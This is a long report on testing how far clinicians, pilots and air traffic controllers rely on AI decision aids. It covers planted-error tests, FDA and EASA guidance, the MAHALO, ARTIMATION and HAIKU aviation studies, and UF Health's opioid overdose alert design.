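Two people who watch the same session may list quite different problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies of three ways to evaluate an interface. In one, evaluators watch users think aloud, and in the other two, they inspect the interface themselves. The average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Agreement is the number of problems both found, divided by the number at least one of them found. If two evaluators list ten problems each and have five in common, they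 agree on 5 out of 15, or 33%.

The disagreement affected experienced evaluators as well as beginners, and serious problems as well as trivial ones. In an earlier study by Jacobsen, Hertzum and Bonnie John, four evaluators analyzed the same videos of four users. Of the 93 problems they found in total, 20% were on all four evaluators' lists and 46% were on only one. Each evaluator also picked the ten most severe problems, and no problem was on all four of those shorter lists.

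A problem that only one evaluator reports may still be real, since the others may have been looking at something else. The formula for finding problems assumes that someone notices every problem a user runs into, so it gives a best-case estimate. Hertzum and Jacobsen thought the simplest remedy was to use more than one evaluator.

When the team plants errors in the AI's answers, it knows beforehand which answers are wrong, so two evaluators should almost always agree on whether a nurse followed one. They can still disagree about whether a glance at the drug chart was a check, or why a nurse ignored a patient's cold hands. The team should write down what counts as a check before the test, and have two people code the recordings independently.

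### How the test changes behavior

Asking people to explain their thinking during a test can make them more careful. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who worked in silence. Saying their thoughts as they occurred made no measurable difference to people's performance, but describing or explaining their thoughts improved it. An observer who keeps asking "Why did you accept that?" may therefore prompt a nurse to catch an error that she would have missed on the ward.

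The FDA considers thinking aloud useful in formative tests but unacceptable in validation tests, because it doesn't reflect how people use a device. This is the right policy for measuring over-reliance. The nurses can work in silence, then watch a recording of their session and explain what they were thinking. Their explanations may omit some of their reasoning or make it seem more orderly than it was, but they can't influence decisions the nurses have already made.

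Nurses in the test see four wrong answers in about an hour, but on the ward they might go days without seeing one. People get worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Noticing a wrong answer from an AI is a different task, but nurses who almost never find an error probably also look less carefully. The 30% measured in the nurses' test may therefore underestimate how often they miss errors on the ward.

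Frequent errors can also distort the result in the other direction, by making nurses reject answers they would normally accept. That would exaggerate under-reliance.

Testing at a realistic error rate takes a long time. If the alert were wrong about only 5% of patients, each nurse would have to review 80 patients to see four errors, which would take four hours at three minutes per patient. A quicker option is to show half the nurses one error in 20 patients and the other half four errors in 20. If the first group follows a much larger share of the wrong alerts, the team knows that the ordinary test overestimates how well nurses catch errors. The team could also put the first error late in the session, after a long run of correct alerts.

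Some participants may suspect that the researchers want to see whether they catch the AI's errors, and once they have caught one, they are likely to look for the next. The team can check for this by comparing how often participants follow the first error they meet, the second and so on, provided it has varied the order so that no kind of error always comes first. Suppose seven of the 15 nurses followed the first error, five the second, three the third and three the fourth. Over-reliance on the first error was 47%, which may be closer to what would happen on the ward than the overall 30%, but with only 15 trials the margin of error on the 47% is about 25 points.

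Other participants trust the test too much. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, someone doesn't check a component's expiry date because they don't expect the researchers to supply an expired one. The FDA calls this a test artifact and doesn't ask for a redesign. A nurse might similarly say that she followed the alert only because she assumed the researchers had checked its answers. Her explanation may be true, but it is also a convenient excuse, and staff on a ward may make the same error because they assume the hospital has checked the software. The FDA warns that many such explanations in a report may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating.

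Researchers can't completely remove participants' suspicion without lying to them. Telling nurses that the alert is sometimes wrong is probably the best compromise, because staff who use it on the ward will know that too.

### What American regulators ask for

The FDA sets out its recommendations in three documents. They are not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores them can expect questions when it applies to sell a device.

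The oldest, the general guidance from 2016, recommends that a validation test include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use it. If nurses respond to the sepsis alert and doctors decide on treatment, the manufacturer should test at least 15 of each. The participants should live in the United States and, with rare exceptions, shouldn't work for the manufacturer. They should use the final design and perform every critical task, meaning every task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all.

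On 3 August 2026, the FDA issued a revised version of its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The consulting firm Research Collective reports that the FDA updated the definitions, rewrote the section on documentation and removed a model report. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the core expectations for validation testing are the same. Neither firm mentions a change to the minimum of 15 participants, so it presumably still applies.

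The FDA chose 15 participants as a practical number for finding faults in an interface. It describes validation testing as mainly qualitative, and says the testing isn't meant to measure how often an error occurs or to meet a numerical limit. A manufacturer could therefore follow the recommendation and still know very little about its device's rate of over-reliance. To estimate that rate, it would need a larger test with enough planted errors.

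The second document covers what manufacturers should send to the FDA. The agency published the final version on 29 May 2026 and began applying it on 1 August. FDA staff explained it at a public meeting in July, and the transcript of that meeting is *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The guidance divides applications into three categories.

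| Category | Typical case | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change that doesn't affect users, uses, surroundings, training, labeling or the interface | A conclusion and short summary |
| 2 | No new or affected critical tasks, or good reasons why test data aren't needed | The above, plus a detailed justification |
| 3 | Critical tasks for which the FDA needs new evidence | A full report with validation test results |

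For devices with critical tasks, the choice between the second and third categories depends on the interface's history of safe use, its complexity and how well existing safeguards work. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that the FDA added this step after its 2022 draft, which would have put all such devices in the third category. She advises companies to have test results ready even if they think they won't have to submit them. A new sepsis alert would probably belong in the third category, since a missed case can be fatal and hospitals have less experience with such software than with a device like a lancet.

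In one of the FDA's examples for the first category, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract but doesn't change the screen. The FDA would expect the company to submit only a conclusion and a summary of the human factors evaluation. But doctors who learned where the old algorithm failed may now check the wrong places. At the meeting, the FDA stressed that the categories determine what companies submit, not how they should test. A careful company would still repeat the test with planted errors from the new version.

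The third document, a January 2025 FDA draft called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is the most relevant to AI. It defines usability partly as whether users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device. The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider how well people and the AI perform together. For AI that helps doctors read medical images, manufacturers usually do this with reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the software.

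According to the draft, people are more likely to misinterpret an AI's output when they have little training in reading such output, when they must act urgently, when no biological mechanism explains the result, or when updates change the model. A sepsis alert meets at least the second condition, because clinicians must act on it quickly.

Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, interpret the draft for usability testers. They advise manufacturers to include over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias in their risk analysis, and to test whether users recognize when to question or override an output. In their example, the maker of a sepsis tool should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the AI is. That is worth testing, but a nurse could explain both and still follow a wrong answer. Adding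 planted errors to the test would show whether she applies that understanding when the AI is wrong.

The January 2025 document still appears to be a draft. The FDA listed finalizing it among its lower priorities for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI was a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale. Planting errors in the output of such a device would be harder than in a yes-or-no alert, because a generated summary can mix correct and incorrect sentences.

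### Seven risks to test for

Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published a guide to these problems in NEJM AI in 2026, for manufacturers and the people who evaluate their devices. They drew on standards, regulators' guidance, research on AI in healthcare and discussions with experts, and concluded that current approval requirements only partly address the risks that arise when people use medical AI. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarizes the seven risks they identified. The ward examples and the last column of this table are this report's additions.

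| Risk | Example on the ward | Could a single test session reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood outputs | A nurse thinks "no" rules out any infection | Yes, especially in the interview |
| Miscalibrated trust | Staff follow wrong answers or ignore right ones | Yes, if the test includes both |
| Automation bias | A nurse skips the bedside check because the alert shows "no" | Partly, but frequent planted errors make people more careful |
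| Loss of skill | Nurses stop noticing cold hands | No, because it develops over months or years |
| Stress from technology | Constant alerts wear staff down | Only early signs |
| Use beyond the intended purpose | Staff start using the alert for children | Rarely, because the researchers choose the patients |
| Errors after system changes or in different modes | Staff don't realize that the alert is paused for maintenance | Yes, if the test includes a change or a pause |

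Automation bias overlaps with miscalibrated trust, but separating them is useful because a nurse who trusts an alert only moderately may still skip checking it when she is busy.

The guide's seven recommendations include defining who will use the system and which tasks belong to people, presenting results clearly, training users where necessary, and having a safe fallback for when the system fails. Mathias and colleagues also want manufacturers to monitor for over-reliance after a device goes on sale, which would help detect risks that a one-hour test can't reveal. They plan to try the recommendations on real devices, so there isn't yet evidence that following them makes those devices safer.

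## Examples from aviation

Ice on an aircraft's wing or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but pilots recover from the two kinds of stall in nearly opposite ways. A computer's advice on how to respond could therefore prevent a crash or cause one, depending on whether it is correct. Researchers can study both cases safely in a flight simulator, where they control when ice forms and when the advice is wrong.

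### Showing pilots how confident an icing aid is

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network-based aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion-based flight simulator. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price's (2012) dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, reports as 70%. The other 15 saw the aid's confidence level for its current advice and for the previous four cases.

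The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price reports that the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They also followed wrong advice more often, especially when they were busy. Price's summary gives no separate rate for how often pilots followed right advice, so the confidence display may also have led them to reject some of it. The drop in stalls suggests that any such loss was smaller than the gain.

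The pilots who saw the updated confidence were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The four-way table of right and wrong advice doesn't capture these reversals, because it records only one decision per case. In a cockpit, a pilot who follows wrong advice may have time to notice that the aircraft isn't recovering and try something else, and a low confidence reading gives the pilot a reason to watch for this.

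In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared status displays, which describe the icing, with command displays, which tell the pilot what to do. Both improved pilots' performance when the information was accurate, but pilots did worse than with no aid when it was wrong. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The researchers therefore preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

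McGuirl and Sarter also asked their pilots to monitor a panel for equipment failures. One failure occurred per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display didn't demand extra attention. Price objects that a task that everyone fails can't show whether one group had less attention to spare, which seems right.

Other experiments have found no benefit from showing confidence. Price had people choose prescription drug plans with an aid that displayed its confidence in several formats, including facial expressions, and none of the formats improved performance or trust compared with no display. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result for people managing uncrewed vehicles. It notes that people in earlier studies showing a benefit had a second task to do at the same time. They may have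 depended more on the confidence information because they had less time to check the advice. The icing pilots fit this explanation because they were also flying an aircraft. If it is correct, confidence scores are more useful to people with less time to check the advice, such as a nurse who has only thirty seconds.

### Advice in the controller's own style

When two aircraft are on converging paths, an air traffic controller can turn either one left or right, and do so early or late. Several of these solutions may be safe, and controllers develop habits in choosing among them. The European project MAHALO investigated whether controllers would respond better to an AI whose solutions matched their habits or to one that explained its solutions.

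An earlier project, MUFASA, had tested the first idea by showing 16 controllers disguised replays of their own past solutions as if a computer had proposed them. The controllers accepted these more often than other solutions and responded faster. But a replay exists only for a conflict the controller has already solved. To give personalized advice on new conflicts, MAHALO needed a model that could predict what each controller would do.

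Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe how they tried to build such a system. They first held a workshop where 14 controllers and other air traffic experts judged whether short traffic scenes would be realistic enough. The experts accepted scenes of two and a half minutes at twice normal speed. The scenes had to be short because each controller could spare only three hours.

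Controllers in Italy and Sweden then solved 36 conflicts each without any advice. Each controller saw six scenes six times each, and the researchers rotated the map to make the repeats hard to recognize. Each scene contained up to 22 aircraft, two of which were heading for exactly the same point at the same height.

From these solutions, the researchers prepared three kinds of advice.

- **Group advice** came from a neural network that learned which turns the controllers as a group tended to choose. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions and the Swedish one from 1,296, including the Italian ones.
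- **Personal advice** was supposed to come from a similar network for each controller, but 36 solutions were too few for it to learn reliably. The researchers instead looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and constructed the personal models by hand.
- **Optimized advice** ignored the controllers' habits. A program adjusted its own settings to keep aircraft apart with the shortest possible detours.

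Four to six weeks later, the same controllers returned to supervise an automated agent that handled the routine traffic and proposed a turn for each conflict. They saw two of the scenes nine times each, once for every combination of the three kinds of advice and three displays. The simplest display showed only a line in the proposed direction. The second added a diagram of which speeds and headings were safe, and the third also explained the solution in words, including the intended distance between the aircraft.

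Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its height. In Sweden they could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. Of the 34 controllers who took part, two had faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

| Site and conflict | Advice that controllers usually accepted as given | Advice that they usually changed |
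|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimized | Personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal | Optimized and group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group | Optimized |

The optimized advice differed between the sites, so the contrast doesn't show that Italian and Swedish controllers think differently. In Italy, the advice came 20 seconds into the scene, proposed a turn of about 15 degrees and left around 7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it came more than 90 seconds into the scene and left about 10.5 nautical miles. Controllers usually have to keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart.

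The personalized advice also didn't always match the controller's own approach. Controllers rated their agreement with the statement "The system solved the conflict the same way I would have." For conflict A in Italy, they rated the optimized advice higher than the advice modeled on their own solutions. This is probably because the researchers had only six examples of each controller's approach to a given conflict, and most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how much room they left. The Italian result for conflict A is therefore little evidence about whether personal fit matters.

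In a second, better test of this, the researchers divided the controllers at each site into two halves by how close the optimized advice came to the distance each controller usually left between aircraft. The half with the closer match generally responded more favorably. For conflict B in Italy, with the full explanation, the median change to the advised distance was zero in that half and 2.57 nautical miles in the other.

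This analysis covers seven measures, three displays and two conflicts at two sites, which allows 84 comparisons. About four would be statistically significant by chance alone. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant results, ten of which favor the closer half. Preferred distance therefore probably affects how controllers respond to advice, although any one of the 11 results could be due to chance.

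### Why a better explanation may lower acceptance

Westin and colleagues expected fuller displays to make controllers respond more favorably. However, the display had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures, and acceptance tended to be slightly lower with fuller displays. For conflict B in Italy, agreement with the group advice rose as the display showed more information, while agreement with the personal and optimized advice fell.

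Westin and colleagues attribute this result to the fuller displays, which showed controllers how much distance the advice would leave between aircraft. A controller who prefers ten miles and sees that the advice leaves seven has a reason to change it, but might have accepted it if the screen had shown only a line. The researchers conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, and that people who understand advice better may rightly accept it less often.

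This principle is sound and agrees with the case for measuring calibration instead of acceptance. However, the experiment can't show that the controllers were right to change the advice, because none of its seven measures compared acceptance with whether the advice was right. The measures were acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, understanding, workload, response time, and the difference between the advised distance and the final one. If a controller widened a safe gap from seven miles to ten, the data show the change but not whether it made the traffic safer or just sent an aircraft on a longer detour.

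*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on MAHALO and a related project, suggests that some changes were unnecessary. Controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because they would have solved the conflict differently themselves. This is under-reliance, but the guidelines don't report how often it happened.

MAHALO's researchers had most of what they needed to test whether controllers' trust in the AI was well calibrated. A simulator can play out every solution and calculate how close the aircraft came and how much farther they flew, whereas doctors cannot replay a patient's case with a different treatment. The team could have planted advice that kept two aircraft apart but sent one of them towards a third. Weeks earlier, it had also recorded how each controller solved the same conflicts. It could have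 used those solutions as rough first answers to see where the AI changed a controller's mind.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that the benefits were greatest when advice closely matched the controller's style and came with little explanation, and that transparency isn't always necessary "as long as the system is effective". This argument makes sense for getting workable solutions accepted quickly, but it is weaker for calibrating trust, because controllers need some way to tell whether the advice is effective in a given case. A model that imitates a controller may also imitate bad habits, and that controller would be the person least likely to object to them. Cocchioni and colleagues partly address this by recommending that developers test personalized systems against performance targets.

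Another of their guidelines is to give advice before the controller has decided what to do. This could save the controller work, but it may remove the protection against over-reliance that comes from deciding first.

### Three pictures of the same solution

The related project, ARTIMATION, kept the advice the same and varied only the explanation. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters and combines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best ones. It favored solutions with short routes and few instructions to pilots.

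Participants saw each solution in one of three displays. The "black box" showed the new routes and the instructions to give. The heat map added green areas where the program had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment at which the controller could still act.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use, and answered questions. Here are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

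| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
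| I would like to use the tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The extra pictures made the solution harder to read without helping people see the reasons for it. Confidence was only slightly higher with the heat map than with the black box. Nearly all of these averages are multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from nine people instead of all 21. With nine people, three of them each choosing one point higher would account for the gap in confidence.

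Hurter and colleagues concluded that explanations aren't always necessary and might be more useful in training. In both projects, more explanation didn't make controllers more favorable to advice on an immediate conflict, although the explanations were quite different. MAHALO's diagram showed the limits traffic placed on any solution, while ARTIMATION's heat map showed what the program had tried. According to Cocchioni and colleagues, explanations seemed more useful for planning and other work with less time pressure.

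The ratings can't show which display would help controllers catch a bad solution. People may prefer the black-box display because it is quick to read, but it would be just as quick to read if the route were wrong. A follow-up study could plant faulty routes and use the drawings to see who copied them.

### Checking cockpit and tower assistants against requirements

The MAHALO and ARTIMATION experiments dealt with a single task, resolving conflicts between aircraft. HAIKU, a larger European project, ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and cost about €8.2 million, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. It developed six AI assistants and a general checklist for designers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes the checklist, which has 165 requirements in eight areas: human-centered design, roles and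 responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamworking, errors and failure management, competencies and training, and organizational readiness. Sense-making, which includes explanations and emergencies, has the most requirements.

The project applied the list to two cockpit prototypes and one for a control tower, usually in a full-day session with each design team.

| Prototype | What the AI does | Who decides | What the review helped to refine |
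|---|---|---|---|
| Startle assistant | Helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock by directing attention to the important instruments | The pilot | How the display shows whether the AI is on, spoken guidance, and measures of workload |
| Re-routing assistant | Suggests three alternative airports when weather or a closure rules out the original one | The crew | Roles and responsibilities, and how the crew makes sense of the suggestions |
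| Tower assistant | Carries out repetitive tasks for a controller | The controller, who can veto its actions | How the controller and the AI interact, and how they handle errors and failures |

The review of the startle assistant produced 27 issues for the team to resolve or test. Besides refining the items in the table, the team considered whether the assistant might interfere with other alarms, how the pilot could stay aware of the wider situation, and whether to adapt the assistant to individual pilots. The team also planned a hazard and operability study, a structured search for ways a system can fail. Even the on/off indicator affects trust, because a pilot who wrongly believes the assistant is monitoring the instruments may wait for a prompt that never comes.

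Of the prototypes, the requirements paper considers calibrated trust most important for the re-routing assistant. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) presented this assistant while it was still in development. Pilots can find their own airport, accept the AI's first suggestion, or look into the reasons behind all three suggestions. Looking into the reasons lets them check the advice, but a crew low on fuel may well take the first suggestion. Tower controllers said they would probably use their assistant when the workload was high, partly so that they wouldn't lose their own skills by using it all the time, but they would then have the least attention to spare for noticing its mistakes.

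The design teams found the reviews useful, which is good evidence that the list helps people find problems, but it doesn't show that pilots rely more appropriately on the revised designs. The project planned a second round of simulations to test the changes, but the requirements paper appeared too early to report them. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists HAIKU's deliverables, including a second validation report on the later tests of all the prototypes.

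In the published test of the startle assistant, described in *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues had only five professional pilots try it in an Airbus A320 simulator. The assistant changed the brightness of the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing and pointed out information the pilot might have missed. The pilots considered it a valuable addition. Their approval doesn't show what a startled pilot would do if the assistant pointed to the wrong instrument, which is when trust in it would matter most.

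In another project, JARVIS, pilots tried a different cockpit assistant in flight simulations. The team measured the pilots' workload and situational awareness and asked about their trust in the assistant. The team was still analyzing the data when CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reported on the tests.

### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation and has published two proposals. NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, a guidance document, was published on 3 June 2026. Issue 2 covered AI that assists people or works with them, and the proposed issue adds advanced automation, where the person may be in another place or not present at all (EASA, 2026).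 The consultation on the proposed issue closed on 12 August. In September, EASA still described both as proposals.

That month, EASA (2026) summarized its approach in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. The agency warned that people may trust an AI's output too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It called for a clear and workable human role, which includes training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the AI and recover from its failures. It also said users should get enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits and outputs.

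EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is a good question for the tower assistant, because a controller who is supposed to veto its wrong actions has to notice them in time. A developer could answer it well by planting wrong actions in a simulation and counting how many of them controllers stop. But EASA's summary doesn't specify a measure of over-reliance or an acceptable rate, so a developer might describe the controller's duties instead.

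EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the AI. For AI tools that approved aviation organizations use, it suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is reasonable if the check works, but experiments on automation bias show that a person who has already seen the AI's answer may not check it independently. An organization that wants to use this exemption should first plant errors in the tool's output and measure how many its staff catch.

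Cocchioni and colleagues presented their guidelines to EASA experts and found that the guidelines added practical detail on explanations for pilots and controllers. EASA's early guidance had already begun to distinguish these explanations from those for developers. This distinction may help explain ARTIMATION's result, since a map of everything an algorithm tried is probably more useful to an engineer debugging it than to a controller with a minute to act. HAIKU's list shares 51 requirements with EASA's guidance and goes further on matters such as staffing and training.

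### Small groups of highly skilled people

Simulators let aviation researchers run tests that would be difficult or impossible elsewhere. McGuirl and Sarter could have a pilot encounter ice repeatedly in one session and let the aircraft stall without hurting anyone. In MAHALO, researchers could show a controller the same conflict nine times and change only the advice and the display, so each controller served as their own comparison. But as in the sepsis test, such frequent problems probably make people more watchful than they would be at work.

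Licensed participants have the skills needed to notice bad advice. In MAHALO, the controllers in Italy had an average of 21 years' experience, and those in Sweden had 16. In a study with untrained volunteers, nobody might catch an error that most controllers would see at once. Such a study might also miss the problem of experts who reject good advice because they have their own way of working. Certification also helps, because a regulator can require evidence before a system enters a cockpit, when it is still fairly cheap to change.

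But such people are scarce. The three-hour limit on controllers' time restricted MAHALO's main test to two conflicts. If each of its 14 Swedish controllers had received one piece of wrong advice and about 30% had followed it, the margin of error would have been 24 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 6% to 54%. With only five pilots, as in the test of the startle assistant, the rate among all pilots could still be as high as 45% even if none of the five followed a wrong prompt.

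Combining data from several sites would help if they ran the same experiment. MAHALO had 32 usable participants, enough to reduce that margin to 16 points, but the researchers had to analyze the two countries separately because they had given controllers different advice and different options in each. Projects could agree on a standard set of conflicts and planted errors, so that each new group of controllers adds to the same data.

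Airlines could collect much larger samples. Their pilots already return to the simulator for regular training and checks, and an airline with 1,000 pilots could add one piece of wrong AI advice to each pilot's session. If 30% followed it, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The airline would need to promise not to discipline anyone over the result, as airlines already do when observers audit ordinary flights. Otherwise, pilots would have good reason to reject every suggestion the AI made during the session.

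## Examples from medicine

A doctor who prescribes an opioid painkiller may never learn that the patient later overdosed, whereas pilots in a simulator find out within seconds whether an aid's advice has worked. The doctor therefore has little chance to learn from experience how far to trust a computer's warning, and that trust depends mostly on how the screen presents the warning and on the doctor's training.

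University of Florida Health (UF Health) uses a machine learning model to estimate which patients are at elevated risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. When a doctor prescribes an opioid to one of them, an alert suggests also ordering naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose. Health systems have usually looked for such patients with simple rules, which often miss 70% to 80% of the people who overdose or become addicted, according to *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes the alert's design from the first sketch to the finished version.

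### From first sketch to live alert

One of the researchers drew the first version before any physicians commented on it. Five primary care physicians, alone or in pairs, then took part in seven sessions of about an hour each on when the alert should appear, how to show the risk and which actions to recommend. Eight other physicians then tried a clickable prototype over Zoom, in two rounds of four. Groups this small are normal at this stage, but they are too small for the final validation test that the FDA recommends.

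| Early idea | Physicians' reaction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The words "high risk", and a red pointer | They would refer the patient to a specialist at once | "Elevated risk", with the recommended actions more prominent than the risk |
| Risk as a multiple or a percentage | "Higher than what?" | "1 in 125" |
| A passive notice at the side of the patient's record | They would stop noticing it, or not act on it | An alert that interrupts the physician who signs an opioid order |
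| The same alert again after six months | They already saw too many irrelevant alerts | A limit of one alert in 12 months |

The team wanted physicians to carefully review the patient's treatment and offer naloxone, but one physician said that when "high risk" comes up, "I am going to send you to a specialist." The team changed the wording before the first round of tests. In that round, none of the four physicians said they would dismiss a patient or suddenly stop an existing patient's opioids, though they would still reconsider prescribing to a new patient. The new wording may not be the only reason, because these were different physicians and the team had changed several things at once.

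Support staff often prepare orders in advance, so the alert appears when the physician signs the order. An earlier alert might not reach the physician. But interrupting people has a downside. One physician already had to override so many unimportant alerts that they worried about overriding an important one.

Physicians in the first round of tests disagreed about how long the alert should wait before repeating. The second prototype used six months, and the final design used 12. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (Hong, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible rule in the live system. The alert does not reappear for a year if the physician orders naloxone, reports that the patient has it or calls the alert irrelevant. It returns after six months if the patient declined naloxone, and after a week if the alert came at the wrong time.

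The sessions also revealed reasons for rejecting an alert that are unrelated to trust. An older alert at UF Health offered naloxone by injection, and one physician said they wouldn't order it there because patients want the nasal spray. In the second round of tests, a physician meant to order naloxone and discuss it with the patient, but selecting "will review/discuss with patient" switched the order to "do not order". Anyone counting accepted alerts would have recorded both cases as rejections.

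### What the risk figures mean

Physicians found a relative risk hard to use without a baseline. A tenfold increase can mean a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A natural frequency gives the number of people affected out of a group, such as "1 in 200". Hong and colleagues expect about 1 in 333 patients with an alert to overdose within three months, compared with 1 in 2,600 at baseline.

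| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Category | "Elevated risk" |
| Relative risk | "About 8 times the usual risk" |
| Percentage | "0.3% within three months" |
| Natural frequency | "1 in 333 within three months, compared with 1 in 2,600" |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a frequency such as 1 in 125 is clearer than a percentage such as 2%. They may be right, but their sessions can't show it, because physicians were reacting to different risks (2% is 1 in 50). One physician in the early sessions thought that 2% "sounds bad", while those in the first round of tests felt that 1 in 125 deserved attention but wasn't alarming. A fair comparison would show 0.8% to some physicians and 1 in 125 to others.

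The displayed risk is also hard to reconcile with the alert's threshold. Nguyen and colleagues describe the patients who trigger the alert as at elevated risk, "about 1 out of 5000 patients". If that figure is the chance of an overdose, it is one-fortieth of the displayed 1 in 125 and lower than the baseline that Hong and colleagues give. If it is the share of patients who trigger the alert, it conflicts with their estimate of 1 in 50.

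Hong and colleagues define the threshold more clearly, as a score in the top 7.5% of the training sample. Their estimate of 1 in 333 is well below the 1 in 125 that physicians saw during the tests. The team would need to test physicians' reactions again, because a physician who takes 1 in 125 seriously may dismiss 1 in 333.

Any single figure is also an average, and patients just above the threshold have a lower risk than those with the highest scores. The software already sorts scores into bands, and two of them, the top 5% and the next 5%, are above the threshold. Showing a separate figure for each band would help physicians match their response to the patient, which is what Lee and See call resolution.

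The figures also imply that many overdoses will happen to patients without an alert. Among 100,000 patients with an earlier opioid prescription, the baseline rate would produce about 38 overdoses in three months. If the alert appeared for 1 in 50 patients, those patients would account for about 6 of the 38 overdoses. If it appeared for the full 7.5%, they would account for about 23. These are rough calculations from published averages, which may not all describe the same group of patients. But even at the 7.5% rate, about four in ten overdoses would happen without a warning, so physicians shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

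### How a display can magnify a model's errors

In *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias*, Militello, Diiulio and Wilson (2025) argue that an interface can worsen or reduce the effects of an AI's limitations, drawing on their work on a machine learning tool that gives physicians overdose alerts. Discussions of bias usually focus on the data and the algorithm, but the display also matters because the harm from a wrong alert depends on how the physician responds.

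Suppose a model flags 40 of every 1,000 patients in one neighborhood and 20 of every 1,000 in another, although both groups have the same risk. If physicians respond by offering naloxone, 20 more people per 1,000 in the first neighborhood go home with a nasal spray that they probably won't need. If the words "high risk" instead lead physicians to send half of the flagged patients elsewhere, the same error causes 10 more people per 1,000 to lose their usual doctor's help with their pain.

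UF Health's checks before launch found no significant differences by race or sex, though Hong and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may be less accurate for smaller groups. Even an unbiased model can do harm if physicians turn patients away because of its alerts. Of 1,000 patients with an alert, about three would overdose within three months. If physicians turned away 500 of them, nearly all 500 would be people who were not going to overdose in that period.

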